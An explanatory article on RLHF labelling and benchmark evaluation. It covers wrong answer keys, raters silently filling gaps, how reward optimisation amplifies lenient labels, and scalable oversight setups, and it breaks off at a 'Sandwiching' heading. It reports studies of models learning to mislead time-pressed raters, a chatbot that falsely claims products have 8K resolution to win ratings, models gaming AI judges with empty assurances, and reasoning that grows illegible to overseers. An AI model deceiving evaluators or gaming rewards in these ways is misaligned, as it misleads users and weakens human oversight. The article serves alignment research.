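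AI reviewers can make similar mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University, describes a problem that asked programmers to mark a feature of the web framework Django as outdated. The tests required a warning whose exact wording the description did not give. The human annotators, who had the fix and the tests, called the tests inadequate, but an AI model with the same material approved them. The model noticed the fault after the researchers gave it general lessons drawn from earlier human reviews. The researchers' definition of an underspecified task addresses this bias by including any task for which necessary information appears only in the fix or the tests.

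### What a bad question does to scores

The most obvious result of a wrong answer key is that correct answers are marked wrong. The AI judge for Humanity's Last Exam has no safeguard against this, because it is instructed only to check whether an answer matches the key.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much their corrections changed models' scores. On the questions whose text or answer they changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 19.0% to 48.9%. Across the full benchmark, the models they tested gained between about 8 and 12 points. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers found errors, because they used AI models' attempts as evidence about which answers were wrong, and corrections that follow the models' answers will raise the models' scores.

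A wrong answer key also leads to wrong answers being marked correct, which is harder to notice because nobody complains. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that an ampoule should be used immediately. An online presentation can give the impression that the limit is one hour, and AI research tools that rely on it often return that answer, which is then marked correct.

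The two kinds of error can even reverse a ranking. If *w* is the share of questions with wrong keys, *a* is a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* is how often it matches the wrong keys, then

$$\text{measured score} = (1-w)\times a + w\times m$$

Suppose 20% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key scores 72%. A second model correctly answers only 85% of those questions but scores 78%, because it makes some of the same mistakes as the question writers and matches half of the wrong keys.

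In programming, tests that check too little also let incorrect code pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a change that the coding tool CodeStory made to SymPy. The change passed the benchmark's tests, but with certain complex coordinates it failed to raise an error that the developers' fix correctly raised.

Tests that require unstated details favour models that have already seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of them, from Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An equally capable programmer who had never seen the release notes could write a sound fix and still fail the tests.

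## What RLHF labellers are shown

A wrong training label can change the model itself, not just distort its score as a wrong answer key does. RLHF labellers rarely have an answer key. Depending on the project, they may have a summary's source text, a prompt that a stranger wrote, three minutes to check a long story, or news of what happened after someone took the AI's advice. Each arrangement makes some flaws easier to see and others harder.

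### Reading the summary before the post

One of OpenAI's early RLHF projects trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Labellers need to read the post to check whether a summary is accurate and complete, but after reading it they are no longer in that reader's position.

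To deal with this, the project had labellers read a post's summaries and write down what they took each one to mean before they saw the post. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations". The labellers then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

One of the paper's examples contains an ambiguity that such a note could catch. A 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, a trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier. He says he had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on dates. The human-written summary begins, "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Someone who has not read the post could easily think he is taking his partner of three years to the beach, but a labeller who has read it knows he has only just met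 the girl and may never notice the other meaning.

Fischhoff's experiments showed that people who learn an answer have trouble remembering how things looked before they knew it. A naive interpretation records that earlier view in writing, so labellers can check it against the post instead of relying on memory.

Stiennon and colleagues report that the notes exposed ambiguities that labellers might have missed if they had read the post first. They base this on experience and do not compare labellers who wrote the notes with labellers who skipped them, so we don't know how many ambiguities the notes exposed or how often they changed a labeller's choice.

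The paper's agreement figures don't resolve this either. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But the researchers had read the same posts, so both groups could have overlooked the same gaps. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, but discussion can spread one person's interpretation to the others as well as correct careless readings.

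### Book summaries

OpenAI's next summarisation project used many of the same labellers but much longer texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers rated the summaries at each stage.

The guidelines listed coherence as a separate criterion: "Ignoring the passage, the summary should not be confusing, ambiguous, or logically incoherent." They also said that a naive reader should be able to tell whom each pronoun refers to. This directs labellers' attention to the right problem, but it asks them to set aside what they have read, and similar requests had little effect in the hindsight experiments. Labellers write a naive interpretation before they read the passage, so they have nothing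 to set aside.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had received, not the rest of the book. This kept them from penalising the model for leaving out something it had never seen, but they could also make the same mistake as the model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A labeller who judged by the passage alone would have had little reason to object.

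To save time, labellers often worked through consecutive sections near the start of a book, so they sometimes remembered details that the model did not have. Wu and colleagues call this "contamination", although they do not expect it to have affected their results. The remembered details could have made a vague summary seem clear or a reasonable one seem wrong.

For the final evaluation, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and wrote their own summaries before rating the model's. They gave whole-book summaries much lower scores than labellers had given the individual stages. Wu and colleagues explain that errors from every stage accumulate in the final summary. A labeller who sees only one stage can approve a faithful summary of text that already contains a mistake, but someone who has read the book can catch the mistake.

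Knowing the plot might also help a rater follow a summary that would confuse anyone else. The researchers still found that many summaries read like lists of events, so this knowledge did not hide every such problem. Every rater had read the books, so there was no comparison group to show how much they filled in for themselves.

### Prompts that someone else wrote

Labellers who rate a chatbot's answers usually see the whole prompt, but they may not know what its author wanted. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on some prompts that labellers wrote and others that users of its models had submitted. The person who wrote "Make this shorter" knows whether the result is for a text message or a legal notice, while anyone else has to guess. The author is also more likely to miss the ambiguity.

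OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that the company tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The paper argues that labellers chosen this way extend the designers' own judgement. Their agreement with the designers is therefore poor evidence that they understood what a user wanted, especially if both groups made the same assumptions about an unclear prompt.

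Personal requests are harder for outsiders to judge. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) examined how people informally test chatbots on tasks that matter to them. Pairs of human raters chose the same answer 94% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40% of the time on prompts adapted to a particular user. The 40% figure has a margin of error of about 43 percentage points because the sample was so small. The raters' comments suggest that they agreed less on the adapted prompts because they had to keep track of more requirements and take the view of a user whose preferences they might not share.

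Telling raters more about the request can help them agree. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), some raters saw only an underspecified question and two answers, while others also saw follow-up questions and replies that clarified what the user wanted. The added context raised agreement between raters by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from raters imagining different users.

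This is a good reason to tell raters what the user wanted, but it doesn't show that they will notice everything a user would. Raters who know that a recipe is for someone with a nut allergy can reject it if it contains almonds. But they may also assume "use the usual substitute" means seeds and find the instruction sensible, when the user doesn't know what the usual substitute is.

Few studies compare how the same people judge responses to their own prompts and to other people's. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams wrote prompts, and each team's leader judged models' responses to all of them. All three leaders judged responses to their own team's prompts differently from the rest, though in different ways. One leader preferred the models trained on the project's data for 50.0% of their own team's prompts and 20.7% of the other teams' prompts. Another preferred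 them for 45.0% of their own team's prompts and 61.9% of the others. When the prompt came from their own team, the third leader more often decided that both models had failed.

If knowing the intent simply made people lenient, all three leaders should have accepted more responses to their own prompts. But the teams wrote different prompts, and some may have been harder than others. To separate the effects of authorship and difficulty, researchers would need to have a prompt's author and outsiders judge the same responses.

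### Users and outside raters

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' labels for the emotions they had meant to express in their own posts with outsiders' labels for the same posts. The outsiders' agreement with the writers ranged from no better than chance to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. A writer's intention can therefore be hard to recover even from the full text.

Researchers sometimes ask outsiders to make up for this by rating conversations as if they were the users, as in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025). Such ratings can match those of the people involved. *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, asked speakers to rate recordings of their own translated conversations, and replacements rated the recordings of those who dropped out. The two groups' average ratings were almost identical after the researchers allowed for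 translation quality and other factors. Usability may be easier to judge from outside than emotion, since a listener can hear a conversation break down.

Human reviewers and AI judges preferred the replies of Carebot, a chatbot for young adult caregivers, to those of a comparison system, but caregivers who used Carebot rated it no higher overall and more often found it too practical. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) gives several possible reasons. The reviewers and AI judges assessed single replies, while the caregivers assessed whole conversations about their own lives. The main AI judge had also written the data used to train Carebot. A judge from another developer split its votes evenly, although it tended to favour answers in a particular position. The raters' lack of first-hand knowledge is therefore only one possible explanation for the disagreement.

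People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose the answers they would prefer to receive, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. An outsider who agrees with a user 65% of the time may therefore be doing almost as well as the user could. Without a repeat test, researchers can mistake ordinary inconsistency for ignorance of what the user wanted.

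### What labellers can look up

Some current labelling projects let raters look up information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a set of human preferences covering tasks such as programming and conversations in many languages. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. The guidelines encouraged them to check claims online but barred them from using AI tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another large collection of preferences, whose guidelines cover both web searches and the use of language models.

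*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that labellers may also open the sources that an answer cites, or preview them in the labelling software. This helps them catch false claims or invented references, but it also means that a rater can learn about the topic partway through a comparison. Someone who found an answer confusing until they read the cited article may forget that it was confusing. The final preference does not record when raters looked something up, so identical labels may come from people with very different knowledge.

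HelpSteer3's labellers could also miss part of a user's intent. Its programming and multilingual prompts came from conversations people had shared online. To make longer examples, the researchers replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with new ones, and labellers saw only the replacements. But users had written their follow-up messages in response to the original replies. If a user wrote "No, the other one", the labeller would have to interpret it without seeing what the user was rejecting.

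For programming answers, the HelpSteer3 guidelines asked labellers to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable. A labeller who already understands the code still has to judge whether someone else could read it, but checking specifically for comments may help them notice missing ones they would overlook when giving only a general preference.

### Raters who run out of time

The strongest argument for giving raters the answer is that they may otherwise reward whatever sounds convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this problem worse. They had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF for two models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote short programs.

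For the reading task, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions saw a story, two possible answers to a question, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose an answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared the reading verdicts with answers chosen by people without a time limit, and the programming verdicts with the results of each problem's full set of tests. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and each saw a question only once.

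RLHF made people more likely to approve the outputs but barely changed how many were correct. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on a reward specific to question answering and another on a reward based on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
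| Reading, specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The right-hand column shows how often raters accepted wrong answers as correct, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people who judged the trained model did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes whether they judged the model before or after its training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

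Raters on the reading task had the source stories, but only three minutes to check an answer against them. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so raters could only look for passages that seemed relevant. The trained model gave them selective or invented quotations and more consistent arguments. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because the model had invented statistics that seemed to prove it.

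After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to follow and more likely to pass the simple tests people tend to write. Its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first one. This happened even when the trained model's pass rate on the benchmark's own tests was much lower, at 26.8% compared with 58.3% before training.

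With a reference answer, raters on the reading task would only have had to check which of two options the model had chosen. The full set of tests would have exposed the faulty programs. Silent repair is a minor concern here, since the outputs' main problem was that they were wrong, not unclear. But Wen and colleagues gave no group of raters the answers, so the experiment measures how poorly raters did under time limits without them, not how much the answers would have helped.

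### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with its training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of the story, and about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

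The original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people in real settings also have to judge answers without reading everything. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper did not mention this, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other information to help them.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model enough of the story. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore made a large difference, but this comparison cannot show whether it mattered more for the model or the reward model.

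The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It did not repeat the human study, whose results still show how easily a persuasive answer can fool someone with three minutes to check it. It also shows the damage an uninformed rater can do, in this case the reward model. A reward model without the source can't learn to prefer a true answer over a false one that sounds equally good.

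### Ratings after the outcome

Sometimes raters don't know what happens after the user takes the AI's advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots would give better advice if raters learned the outcome first. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what would happen after the conversation, and the rater sees this before giving a rating.

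In the main experiment, a chatbot helped people shop using a table of three products and their features, some marked as unspecified. Users could not see the table, so they had to ask the chatbot whether a product met their requirement. Researchers scored the result as 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement, and up to 1 if it did, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

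An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, while a rating in hindsight depends on what does happen. In simplified form,

$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible situation, such as the television having or lacking a feature, and *U(s)* is how good the user's choice would be in it. *b(s)* is the user's belief in *s* after the conversation, and *p(s)* is the probability of *s* in the simulation. The chatbot's words can change *b* but not *p*, because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the user.

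Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure it's right. If a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1, the purchase has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest chatbot would lead the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0. The dishonest chatbot therefore looks better until the television arrives and the customer finds that it lacks 8K, which makes the purchase worth −1.

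The researchers tested this by training Llama models from Meta on about 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model, rather than people, supplied the preferences and the simulated outcomes. Satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings, but the real value of users' choices fell below zero. Both rose during training on simulated outcomes. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that products had 8K resolution, while the one trained on simulated outcomes said that none of them did.

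The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy something. Those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
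| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one gave much worse advice. They could not see the table containing the facts they needed to tell the two apart, so thinking harder would not have helped.

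Unlike Baron and Hershey's participants, the customers in this experiment had less information than the chatbot they were rating. When the television arrived without 8K resolution, they learned something that had been available to the chatbot when it gave its advice. The outcome was therefore good evidence of whether that advice was truthful.

That reasoning fails when the chatbot doesn't know either. If it says that a product's resolution is unspecified, and the customer buys the product anyway and is disappointed, a low rating penalizes the chatbot for the customer's bad luck. Ratings after the outcome can also miss bad advice that leads to no purchase. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no new information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television would not have learned that it was suitable.

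## How lenient labels change the trained model

When raters silently fill gaps in an answer, their recorded preferences do not show it, so training on those preferences can teach a model to leave things out. Whether this happens depends partly on what else raters like about the incomplete answers.

### From the label to the reward

Reward models turn the gap between two scores into a predicted preference using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is often written as σ(gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

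Suppose an assistant writes two answers to the router question. The complete one tells the owner to hold the reset button until the power light flashes, then rejoin the Wi-Fi with the password on the label. The shorter one leaves out the second step, so an owner who tries the old password can't get back online.

The scores in this example are invented. The complete answer is worth 2 points, and raters without the manual deduct 2 points for the missing step. Raters with the manual already know about the password on the label. Their repair rate is 75%, so they deduct only 0.5. In the second half of the table, both groups also give the shorter answer 0.7 points for brevity.

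| | Uninformed raters | Informed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the complete answer | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the shorter answer | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of preferring the complete answer | 88% | 62% |
| Score of the shorter answer with the brevity bonus | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Chance of preferring the complete answer | 79% | 45% |

Leniency alone narrows the complete answer's lead, and the brevity bonus then reverses the informed raters' preference. The shorter answer wins whenever

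$$\text{bonus} > (1 - \text{repair rate}) \times \text{penalty}$$

For uninformed raters the bonus would have to exceed 2 points, but for informed raters anything over 0.5 is enough.

The reward model then learns this preference. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training that minimises the average of −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). If raters choose the complete answer 45% of the time, this loss is lowest when the complete answer scores 0.2 points below the shorter one. The informed raters' own scores have the same gap, so the reward model has learned its labels correctly.

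### From the reward to the model's answers

A 45% preference sounds close to a tie, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Developers usually reward the model for high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, a fully optimised model produces the two answers in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{complete}}{\text{shorter}} = \text{starting ratio} \times e^{(r_{\text{complete}} - r_{\text{shorter}})/\beta}$$

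Suppose the model starts by writing each answer half the time and β is 0.1. The informed raters' gap of −0.2 multiplies the starting ratio by e⁻², or about 0.14, so the trained model writes the complete answer 12% of the time. With the uninformed raters' gap of 1.3, it almost always writes the complete answer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised training for a different bias, raters' preference for answers that agree with them. It finds that optimisation amplifies the bias even if the reward model has unlimited data. Real training is less exact, because data and computing power are limited and developers can stop it early.

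Even if leniency only narrows the good answer's lead, as in the example without the brevity bonus, it can matter when that answer is rare to begin with. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to be useful for later optimisation. On that view, a fall from 88% to 62% does little harm. But if the starting model includes the password step only once in 100 answers, training with the informed raters' gap of 0.5 raises that to about 60%, while training with the uninformed raters' gap of 2 raises it to nearly 100%.

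### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels helps when raters make random mistakes. If raters who prefer the complete answer 79% of the time accidentally press the wrong button in a fifth of comparisons, the recorded preference falls to 67%. The complete answer still leads, and more labels make that lead easier to detect.

Experiments support this tolerance of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly swapped preferred and rejected answers in several datasets and found that reward models were fairly robust to it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that accuracy can understate the damage. Swapping 16% of labels for one model and 33% for another halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, while accuracy fell less.

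Silent repair is different because it pushes labels in the same direction each time, so more data makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. With 100 comparisons from the informed raters, the recorded preference for the complete answer would typically land within about 5 points of 45%, so the complete answer might win by luck. With 10,000, it would typically land within about half a point of 45%, and the shorter answer would be almost certain to win.

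*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work in the same conditions can make the same errors, and that averaging their labels does not cancel these errors out. The paper argues that a reward model will probably absorb such a bias, but the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. Raters who all read the same manual would present the same problem.

Adding uninformed raters could help. A reward model usually receives no record of what each rater knew, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training averages over such hidden differences. The reward model therefore ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. In the router example, an equal mix of informed and uninformed raters would prefer the complete answer 62% of the time. The shorter answer would win only if informed raters supplied more than about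 85% of the labels.

### When leniency is harmless

Sometimes the lenient score is right. If the assistant serves network technicians who already know where to find the password, the missing step causes them little trouble, and an informed rater predicts their experience better than an uninformed one. The leniency becomes a problem when developers train a model on experts' ratings and release it to people without that expertise.

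Leniency also has no effect on a comparison when both answers have the same flaw. If neither mentions the password, the rater deducts the same amount from both, whether that is 2 points or 0.5, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. But the model cannot learn from such a pair to include the missing step, even if the raters notice the omission.

The brevity bonus may also be unrealistic, because raters and reward models often favour longer answers, which would help the complete answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, so the reward model relied more on length when the labels carried no useful information. When longer answers are favoured, an incomplete answer needs some other advantage, such as a more confident tone, to score higher.

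With false claims, the danger comes from uninformed raters. Suppose the shorter answer instead names the wrong button, and its confident tone earns it 0.7 points from every rater. Raters without the manual deduct nothing for the error and prefer the false answer 67% of the time, while raters with the manual deduct 2 points and prefer the true answer 79% of the time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) argues that RLHF can produce deception in this way when evaluators see only part of what happened. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which raters had too little time to check, raised the same concern.

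### Training for the correct answer alone

If informed raters forgive gaps, training on their labels should produce models that are often right but hard for outsiders to follow. A reward that depends only on the final answer is an extreme case. It deducts nothing for a missing or confusing step because the explanation isn't checked. A rater with a repair rate of 100% would also deduct nothing, but because they fill in the gaps themselves.

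Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested how rewarding a model only for correct final answers affects its explanations. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct.

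The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions from different stages of training were valid. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

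Contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions before this training, but became slower and less accurate as it continued. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to check its work.

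This supports the prediction that a reward which ignores an explanation can make it worse, but it does not show that informed raters have the same effect. A person with the reference answer would presumably object to an unintelligible solution, even if they forgave a skipped step. The solutions also became longer, so unlike in the router example, the model did not learn to save words by leaving things out.

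### Weaker readers as a remedy

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to keep the solutions readable by adding a second model, the verifier, which judged solutions without seeing the correct answer. The main model, called the prover, was initially trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier. The prover's task was to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier when in its "helpful" role, and convincing wrong ones when in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on examples from both roles, and the process repeated.

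In the helpful role, a correct solution received a higher reward the more convincing it was. A correct solution that was less convincing than the average attempt at the same problem received −1. The program that had the answer checked correctness, and a reader without the answer judged the explanation.

By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were much more accurate, and contractors could check them just as well as they could at the start. But according to OpenAI, the method improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

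The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A capable verifier might accept a poor explanation because it can work out the missing parts, which would be a machine version of silent repair. Kirchner and colleagues instead suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Their human ratings for the same-size verifier came from a flawed pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practised or more tired.

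The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so a verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also note that the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which could explain part of its poor result.

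### Readability in reasoning models

Many newer models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three early reasoning models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, although their final responses were coherent. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read, so this kind of training need not produce gibberish.

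Some of the gibberish may not have come from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, an online research note, repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Hosting can evidently affect how readable a model's output seems, so the original result is weak evidence about rewards.

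A coherent chain of thought can also skip steps that only a strong model can fill in, just as an expert may skip steps that only another expert would know. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) looks at whether a model's written reasoning is explicit and reliable enough to lead a separate verifier to the same answer, and whether the model relied on that reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either. Both improved when the researchers first trained the model on a small set of high-quality examples. Rewarding these qualities alongside correctness also improved both, without reducing accuracy or requiring expert examples.

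### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Rewarding a model for a correct final answer also reinforces any faulty reasoning that led to it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies several types of such solutions from a model trained this way. In one, the model calculates x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the answer is still 5. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but the division is valid because x turns out to be 2.

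The type most relevant to informed raters is the "miracle step", where the correct expression suddenly appears after invalid or disconnected reasoning. A rater who has just seen that expression in the reference solution could recognise it and move on, while a reader without the solution may wonder where it came from. The paper did not test people for this. It proposes a reward based on a marking scheme that covers the reasoning as well as the answer, but the experiments on AI judges showed that a judge with a marking scheme can still give credit for steps that depend on an error.

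*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines the same mismatch in grade-school mathematics, so it isn't confined to hard problems. *FAPO* (2025) found that solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning persisted steadily throughout training. These solutions helped at first, because a model that could not yet produce a fully correct solution could still learn from a partly correct one. Once the model could solve problems properly, rewarding flawed solutions risked reinforcing bad reasoning. Lenient labels may therefore do more harm late in training than early on.

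### Training with and without the answer

A direct test would be to train one model on labels from informed raters and another on labels from uninformed raters, then compare how well outsiders could follow each model's outputs. No published study appears to have done this, but several come close.

Liang and colleagues found that rating advice after its outcome also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on ratings after the outcome scored 0.50. But the main flaw in these experiments was false claims, and the study did not test whether the answers left out anything a customer needed.

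In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and varied what the AI judge knew. They asked the judge "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on its probability of saying yes. Even when the judge did not have the correct answers, training raised the model's accuracy from about 30% to over 90%. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as the claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

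Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse, because the model learned phrases that fooled most of them. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% was nearly enough. A few judgements made with the correct answer can therefore protect against persuasive errors. But the comparison measured only accuracy, so the solutions could have become harder to follow without changing the result.

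Another of their experiments suggests that what the judge is asked matters as well as what it knows. The researchers gave the model the correct answer to each problem during training, then gave it random answers in the test. Models rewarded for correctness tended to defend whatever answer they received. When the researchers instead asked the judge whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one, the trained model mostly ignored the false answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

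In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), researchers trained language models using several existing reward models, with and without a reference answer in the reward model's prompt. The results were consistently better without it. The paper suggests that the reward models had learned to score answers without references, so the unfamiliar prompt may have made their scores less reliable. The references were also written by AI, not by experts. The result is a reason not to simply add references to an existing system, but it is poor evidence of silent repair.

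*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is the closest comparison with human labellers. It gave some people privileged information about the true reward and learned a reward function from each group's preferences. The labellers compared an agent's behaviour rather than written answers, so there was no reader for whom a step might have been missing.

To isolate the effect of silent repair, researchers could have both groups label the same pairs of router instructions and train a separate model on each group's labels. They would then give each model's instructions to people who have only the router and count how many get back online. An expert would need to check the instructions for false claims separately, because the model trained on informed raters' labels could make fewer false claims and still leave more people stuck.

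## Scalable oversight experiments in which someone knows the answer

The router experiment would need an expert to check the instructions for false claims. Researchers develop scalable oversight for tasks where no such expert exists, so nobody can tell whether an overseer's verdict on them is right. To test their methods, researchers use tasks that someone has already solved, and usually keep the solution from the people who play the overseers.

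| Design | Who judges | Who knows the answer | Where repair could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts with help from an AI model | Experts or an answer key, at the end | A participant who knows part of the subject completes the model's explanation |
| Debate over a hidden passage | Someone who has not read the passage | The debaters, the researchers and the answer key | Researchers who review the transcript find an argument clearer than the judge could |
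| Debate with nothing hidden | Someone who sees the whole task | The researchers and the answer key | A judge who already believes the right answer completes a weak argument for it |
| Critiques of planted flaws | A rater with a description of the flaw | The rater | The rater reads the known flaw into a vague critique |

### Sandwiching

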